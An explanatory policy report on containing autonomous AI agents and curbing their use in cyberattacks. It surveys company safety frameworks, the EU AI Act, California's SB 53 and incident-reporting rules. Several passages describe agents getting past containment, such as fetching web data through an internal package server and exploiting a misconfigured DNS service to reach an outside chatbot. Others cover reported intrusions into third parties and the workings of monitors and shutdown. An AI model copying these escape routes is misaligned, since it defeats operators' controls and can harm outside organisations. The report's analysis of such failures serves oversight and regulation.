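# Rules for containing autonomous AI agents and limiting their use in cyberattacks

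## What containment means and where rules can apply

An autonomous AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, that plans and carries out many steps without a person approving each one. By 2026 such agents could find software flaws and write working attacks on them. Governments, standards bodies and the companies that build the models have responded with rules, some meant to keep agents inside the computer systems where their operators put them and others meant to stop people from using agents in cyberattacks. The rules range from company promises to statutes with civil penalties. Interest in these rules rose sharply between July and September 2026, when developers and testers disclosed that agents under test had reached, and in some cases broken into, the systems of outside organisations.

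### A coding agent that may not browse

In an invented example, an online bicycle shop's program for calculating postage fails a test, and the shop's programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent consists of a model and some scaffolding, which is ordinary software that passes the model's output to a terminal and returns the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, describes agents in much the same way in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and adds that the tools allow "a range of discretionary actions". This discretion makes the agent both useful and risky, because the programmer has asked for a working program and let the agent decide how to produce it.

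She lets the agent install packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers combine into larger programs, but doesn't let it browse the web. To enforce this, she runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the usual limits: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone explicitly grants them. The shop's agent can access only one folder. Its only network connection is to an internal package server, which downloads packages from the internet and keeps copies.

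Now suppose the fix needs a table of postal rates from a public website. The agent tries the site and the connection fails. It then finds that the package server will download from any address, and uses the server to fetch the table. The test passes, and the agent has in effect browsed the web through a connection the programmer allowed on purpose. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* says that a sandbox protects fully only if every relevant effect passes through its controls, and that a single unfiltered channel is enough to defeat it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, had already warned that sandboxes designed for traditional software may not hold advanced agents. Ordinary programs, unlike the agent in this example, do not look for another route when a connection fails.

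In its technical report on the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI describes a research environment that supplied software packages through an internal server so that agents would not contact public registries directly. That server became the agents' main route to the internet.

Containment is broader than sandboxing and covers isolation, limits on network access and credentials, monitoring, and the ability to stop the agent. A containment failure occurs when an agent reaches systems or networks its operator did not intend it to reach, which can happen even if the agent stays inside its sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, had such a case in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents were able to act against real people and organisations without escaping the sandbox because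 the testers had deliberately given them internet access.

A rule that requires only "a sandbox" may require very little. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) offers a stricter definition, under which the environment must also have explicit means of monitoring, intervening and capturing evidence, so a locked container without monitoring would not qualify.

### Two risks that share one skill

In a second story, a thief rents the same coding agent and tells it to break into the bicycle shop's payment system, and the agent does. This is cyber misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to attack. In the first story, nobody wanted an intrusion, and the agent exceeded its bounds while doing a legitimate task.

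Experts classify cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places cyberattacks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also separates them. It defines "cyber offence" as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and "loss of control" as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The postage agent fits neither definition well. There was no attacker, and the programmer could have shut the agent down at any moment had she known what it was doing. It is debatable whether she could still reliably *direct* it.

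Policy debates often treat the two risks as one because both grow as models get better at breaking into computers, but the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can check customers' identities, reserve its strongest models for trusted users, and run classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Identity checks would not help in the bicycle shop case, because the programmer is an honest customer. Classifiers might, since they may also catch steps an agent takes on its own. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but those guardrails were not running in the test. Containment rules would not stop a thief who runs a model on a private machine, because the thief chooses the agent's permissions and will leave the internet connection open.

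NIST's request for information covers models that "pursue misaligned objectives" but expressly excludes comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. NIST has separate draft guidance on misuse, so a company that followed advice from only one of these efforts would be unprepared for the risk covered by the other.

California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, uses different categories. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes among catastrophic risks a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and, separately, a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. A hacker who supervises an agent step by step seems to fall outside both clauses, even if the attack does enough harm to meet the law's high threshold. Yet the legislature names AI-enabled hacking among the dangers in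 its findings.

### Why developers test with the safeguards off

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes one for cyber skills, ExploitGym, in which an agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the V8 engine that runs code inside web browsers, and the core of the Linux operating system. The best results Siddik lists are 157 solved tasks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both since superseded.

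OpenAI runs this evaluation without the classifiers that protect its public products, to estimate the model's maximum ability. With the filters on, a low score could come from either a weak model or a strong filter. The model's ability without filters matters because users find prompts that get around them, and anyone who steals a model can try to remove its safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* therefore requires its signatories to give evaluators access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories must also draw out the model's abilities as skillfully as relevant attackers could, and test how well the safeguards withstand attack.

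In such an evaluation, a model that is good at breaking into computers runs with its filters off and under instructions to break into something. Only the containment keeps it from reaching everyone else's computers, which is why Siddik treats the evaluation environment as part of the security boundary. A benchmark score doesn't measure how well that boundary holds.

Realistic tests are harder to contain. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. An offline test would be safer, but it could underestimate what such an attacker would achieve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so an artificial test may also miss dangerous abilities. A configuration error can also leave a supposedly offline test connected to the internet. OpenAI's (2026) post on outside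 testers describes this happening in an exercise at the security company Irregular, where the models had been told they had no internet access.

The EU code addresses part of this hazard. Signatories must consider the risks to "model security" of giving evaluators deeper access, and protect the evaluations accordingly. That wording fits the theft of a model better than it fits an attack by the model on a third party.

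### Six points at which a rule can apply

A rule can act on either risk at six points, from the first test of a model to the lawsuit after the damage.

1. Testing: a duty to test cyber skills in a secure environment could expose a dangerous ability before release and keep the test itself from doing harm, but it could not establish how the model will behave in every later setting.
2. Security of internal use: limits on network access and credentials, with monitoring, could stop a developer's own agents from reaching outside systems, but not an attacker who runs a model elsewhere.
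3. Release and access: restrictions on who may use a model, and with which filters, could keep it from many attackers, but could not prevent a breach by a model still inside the company.
4. Incident reporting: prompt notice could help other developers and possible victims prevent a repeat, but it comes too late for the first breach and never comes for one that nobody detects.
5. Emergency shutdown: the power to stop a model could cut a breach short, but only once someone has noticed it and decided to act, and only for copies within that person's reach.
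6. Liability: the prospect of paying for damage could persuade companies to spend more on containment beforehand, but it could not undo the damage or deter an attacker whom no court can reach.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates the gap in the third point. The model that carried out most of the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. California's definition of "deploy", in the text that AGORA reproduces, excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so testing a model does not trigger the report that a developer must publish when it deploys one. However, the same law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

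Whether an event must be reported depends on how each rule defines an incident. California's rule covers a "critical safety incident" and the EU's a "serious incident", and an event can meet one definition but not the other.

Shutdown, one of the six, is harder in practice than it sounds. Feng and colleagues point out that interrupting an agent leaves open what happens to actions already in progress. The system might abort them, finish the current step or try to reverse it. Stopping an agent also cannot recall a password it has already posted elsewhere. Shutdown also depends on people deciding to use it. In late June 2026, when an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents scanning the internal research network, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Copies outside the developer's control are harder still to shut down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and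 Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of one frontier-AI bill that the shutdown duty covered only models that developers control, which leaves out copies that other people have downloaded.

On liability, Bengio and colleagues observe that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Making them bear more requires establishing who is to blame. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* notes that the model's choice would have been a serious crime if a human had made it. It also argues that earlier benchmarks gave good reason to expect that models with their safeguards disabled would have this ability. The second point may be more useful in court, because negligence claims commonly depend on what the defendant could have foreseen.

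### Which rules have legal force

A binding law imposes duties that a state can enforce. Examples are California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

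A bill is a proposed law and binds nobody until it is enacted, but even a vetoed bill can influence later law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the law of that name to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He then convened a group of experts to work out a policy framework for AI models.

Agency guidance is a government body's advice on good practice. One example is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary and which the government intends to feed into an international standard. NIST's request for information is weaker still, since it only asks the public questions. In a voluntary framework, a company writes its own plan for what it will do as its models grow more capable, and it can change that plan unless a law prevents it. According to Bengio and colleagues,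 most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary in February 2026.

These categories overlap, and a document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. The EU code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this by other means. SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, so a developer that violates its framework also violates state law. Federal guidance can become binding in a similar way. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent, and a developer that chooses the substitute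 but fails to meet it violates SB 53.

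## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

### Summit promises and a revoked order

The first rules on dangerous AI abilities were promises that companies made to governments. In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models for cyber and other risks before release and protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. At the first international summit on AI safety, held that November at Bletchley Park in England, several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release.

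Sixteen companies went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level. The companies chose their own levels, and the commitments gave nobody the power to check them.

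The United States also had a binding rule for a time. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could find software flaws and write attacks on them. The order required only disclosure, so a developer could report an alarming result and still release the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

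The companies' own safety frameworks remained, and state and EU laws have since required large developers to publish them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks.

### Where each company draws the line on hacking

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still applied to a new model in September 2026, sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

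A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many important, well-protected systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI describes the level below Critical most clearly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and EU law. That document's middle cyber tier covers a model that gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets".

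In capture-the-flag exercises, where contestants break into specially prepared systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. These scores prompted OpenAI to begin planning as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical ability in a model called Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. Under its practice, that doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and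 began monitoring Astra's agents for risky actions. The announcement included no scores, so outsiders could not check the judgment. On 1 September, after more testing, *Path to Astra* confirmed the model as OpenAI's first to be designated Critical.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale". The definition attaches no number to "severe", which makes the threshold harder to locate. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold below the cyber threshold. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the cyber threshold and draw up a response. They may instead move the alert threshold if they judge the risk acceptable and the cyber threshold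 still distant.

Once a model passes the threshold, Google needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it outside the company. Google also recommends protecting the weights at "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to a standard from the research organisation RAND. It considers stricter security probably unwarranted for cyber, because automated defence could reduce the harm from a stolen model and the extra security would slow innovation.

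Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its table covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic's cyber thresholds are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for California's SB 53 and which sorts cyber offence into tiers. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the scaling policy as the voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond what regulators require.

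Under the February 2025 version of Meta's framework, staff started from particular disasters, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable one. If it would, and safeguards could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help but did not uniquely enable the disaster, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" sets a high threshold for stopping development, because a model that only matches a rival's is unlikely to meet it.

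### Internal use and the test environment

Most of these safeguards address theft of the model or misuse by customers, rather than an agent breaking out of a test. The frameworks differ a good deal on that last risk.

Google's misuse safeguards apply "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google assesses risky internal uses under other thresholds, including one for models stealthy and self-aware enough that it cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. A model could be an excellent hacker without meeting that threshold. Google's framework includes, among its examples of Security Level 2+ measures, requiring staff to process untrusted inputs in a sandbox to protect the model's weights.

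OpenAI's compliance framework has a similar gap. It states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic), but lists this among the measures against insider threats. It covers internal use only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and only in some cases. The *Preparedness Framework* covers more internal use, but it requires safeguards against severe harm during development only at the Critical level. The prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If the prototype belonged at the same level, OpenAI's most relevant commitment, to safeguards during development, did not yet apply to it.

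OpenAI wrote its detailed rules for test environments after that breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes. Network controls must hold even if an agent compromises one supporting service, as happened with the package server in July. The company also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at each token, a small unit of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the activity it monitors.

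In November OpenAI set out its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds from a central "Control Room". The stop acts on the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch.

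Even a fast shutdown mechanism depends on someone using it. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. If OpenAI classed this as a breach of a critical boundary, the response fell well short of the 30-minute rule it had published a month earlier. Detection was still far better than in July, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

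The strict isolation also ends before release. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model for ordinary work, it gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. From then on, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's good behaviour, filters and monitoring.

None of this was in the *Preparedness Framework* itself when OpenAI announced it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and said the framework for this was still in progress. The delay raises a legal question because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and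 it is unclear whether a blog post counts as part of one.

Anthropic handles internal use of its models mostly through reporting. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must cover an unreleased model if that model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. When the company finds that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". These measures might well catch an agent that misbehaves, but the policy's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe, which is far more serious than breaking into another company's servers. The policy also sets no rules on network access during tests.

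### Releasing strong models to defenders first

The same skill that lets a model attack software can help defenders find and fix flaws, so withholding a strong model from everyone also deprives defenders of it. In April 2026, Anthropic responded to this problem with Project Glasswing. It kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale but gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, before the government reacted to Mythos.

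Professional security testers break into systems with the owner's permission, but their requests can look identical to a criminal's. For Fable 5, Anthropic expected to block such work, including exploit development and credential theft, until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Honest testers without special access would therefore lose a useful tool, at least for a time.

OpenAI's comparable scheme, Daybreak, offers stronger cyber abilities only to defenders and researchers who pass a review. For everyone else, the company uses filters. It also investigates suspicious users after the fact, which lets it connect activity across several accounts.

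A head start for defenders is valuable only while attackers lack an equivalent model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards, also takes into account what attackers can already do. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic developed the scale with its Glasswing partners and that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives an attacker something beyond what is already widely available, or greatly reduces the effort needed. For example, finding the Log4Shell flaw before its disclosure would have given an attacker a major advantage, but finding it today would give none because ordinary scanners can already detect it.

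Vetting users does little to contain agents, since a trustworthy defender's agent can act outside its limits as easily as anyone else's. The company alone also decides who counts as a defender, which gives it considerable influence over whose software gets repaired first.

### Promises to pause

The Seoul commitments included a promise to stop if safeguards fell short. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found in its AI Safety Index that companies had weakened such promises. Independent experts grade each developer for the index, using public documents and the company's answers to a questionnaire. The grades are judgments, but anyone can check this finding against the companies' own texts.

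Anthropic's first scaling policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will now delay if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own measures lag behind theirs. If some rivals are close to matching its model but careless about safety, which seems at least as likely, the policy does not commit Anthropic to delay.

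The term "highly capable" is also narrow and covers only models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Hacking ability alone, however great, would not trigger either commitment.

Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is much weaker than a promise to do so.

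The other two companies' frameworks also take competitors' releases into account. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment. Google may accept a release partly because a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected, since Google's own model would then add little risk. Each clause is defensible on its own, but together they mean that one careless developer could cause several more careful companies to loosen their rules.

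Companies can still act more strictly than they have promised to. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

### The case for company rules and the case against

The strongest argument for leaving these rules to developers is that they can act quickly. OpenAI published its judgment on Astra within a day of reaching it and restricted work on the model at once. Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite. Few legislatures could have changed rules that quickly or specified a detector that reads a model's internal activity at every token. Developers are also the first to know what a new model can do. Their early experiments gave lawmakers something to copy, and GovAI credits company frameworks as a foundation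 for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

The company that wants to release a model also defines the danger, runs the tests and interprets the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review of that version, criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High cyber threshold vague and notes that a model might give human hackers enormous help long before it automates their work.

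Outsiders can correct some of this if companies give them access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI invited them voluntarily and could decide not to do so next year.

A company can change who carries out its safety framework as easily as it can change the text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

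In December 2025, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 for putting safety commitments into law, so that they "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Ten weeks later it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It did so openly and published an explanation. SB 53 requires little more than that, because it lets developers rewrite their own frameworks.

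## Binding laws in the European Union and three US states

Four laws turn parts of these company frameworks into legal duties: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In early December 2026, only the EU and California laws were in force. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU law requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks. The state laws mostly require them to publish how they handle such risks, follow what they publish, and report a narrow class of incidents. None of the four laws specifies how to contain an agent during a test.

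### Article 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. The Act sets no revenue threshold for these duties, so a start-up with one very large model has the same duties as Google.

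Article 55 sets out four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
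4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 gives no figure for acceptable risk, no list of tests and no deadline in days. Its wording on development is broad, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It is therefore unclear how much of the article applies to a prototype that the developer never means to sell.

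Guidelines the Commission published in 2025 narrow the gap somewhat by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If a model eventually reaches the market, the duties therefore cover its development as well. It is less clear whether they cover a prototype that stays in the laboratory.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Most of the operational detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter expands the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

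Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; cyber offence; and loss of control. For cyber offence, the Code mentions automated discovery of software flaws, exploit writing and the scaling up of attacks. For loss of control, it lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. A signatory must assess cyber offence even if its own policy has no threshold for it, as is the case with Anthropic's scaling policy. The Code also points to some hazards particular to agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) highlights two of them, adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems.

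A signatory training a model that it expects to be good at hacking first works out how the model could cause large-scale harm, for example by letting a small gang attack several power grids at once. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. These tiers must be based on measurable capabilities, and at least one must require capabilities the model does not yet have. The company must also leave a safety margin because its tests may underestimate what the model can do.

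The signatory may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess the risk again. This resembles the unconditional promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026, but signatories have considerable discretion because they define "acceptable" themselves. The Code adds scrutiny by the AI Office, which has legal powers. Signatories give the office their framework and, by the time they release a model, a report explaining the test results and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

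The Code also lets signatories choose whichever safeguards are appropriate to the risk. Its examples include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, access for vetted users first, and ways to identify and monitor agents.

The Code's security commitment requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to keep out, including outsiders and their own staff, and to protect the model's weights against them with measures such as encryption and strict access limits. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider, so signatories must reduce the chance that it copies itself out of the company by running it in sandboxes such as virtual machines and isolating the code it runs.

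This part of the Code comes closer to a containment rule than any other provision in the four regimes, but its purpose is only to stop the weights from leaving. A sandbox could do that and still let an agent attack a stranger's server over the internet, because the agent doesn't need to take its weights along. OpenAI's compliance framework, which lists sandboxing among its measures against insider threats, probably reflects this provision.

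### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. In the wording that Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
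- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code turns "without undue delay" into days. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises most of the timetable, which depends on the type of incident:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
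| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company has five times as long after a death as after a power cut, presumably because the drafters thought that damage to infrastructure was more likely to spread during the company's investigation.

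The five-day category matters most for autonomous agents. The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so an intrusion counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Under the Code, signatories must report serious breaches by a deadline whether or not those harms follow. A company that hasn't signed could argue that it has no equivalent duty.

After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must describe the chain of events, the harm and the model's part in it, and analyse the root cause. They must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, since others may learn of harm caused by a model before its developer does.

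This is hard without good records. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm network act legal, the clues that precede an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident. The Code therefore calls for companies to collect relevant information continuously. For an agent that takes thousands of steps overnight, that would mean keeping logs before there is any sign of trouble. Signatories must keep the documentation on an incident for five years.

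A separate reporting duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, mostly concerns the Act's rules for these systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the new dates for the main high-risk requirements as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55. Under the Omnibus, incident reports about systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model go to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The reporting periods stayed the same, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes.

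### Companies that did not sign, and the powers of August 2026

Meta publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Article 55 binds both companies regardless. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that has not signed the Code compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that such a company may receive more requests for information.

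Lawyers disagree about how much protection signing the Code gives. *Regulating AI Agents* describes compliance with the Code as creating a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but Article 55 grants that presumption to companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards written at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, developers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Code therefore gives signatories a convenient way to argue that they comply, but the Commission can still reject the argument.

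Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, either itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No state agency has comparable powers under the three American laws.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, refuses access or gives misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code carries no fines of its own, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting the amount. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

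### Whom the state laws cover

The three state laws share most of their text. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, that aligned the law with California's. Illinois followed in July. Its bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

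All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by training an existing model further. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all the civil penalties described below, apply only to large developers.

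The states' computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above it, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law firm also notes that developers without an office in one of the states are covered if they serve users there. New York's law explicitly covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

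A threshold based on a fixed number of operations is easy to check but is only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model may be very good at hacking. California's legislature anticipated this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

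### Frameworks that the companies write themselves

The frontier AI framework that a large developer must publish and follow has to cover ten topics, which include:

- how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
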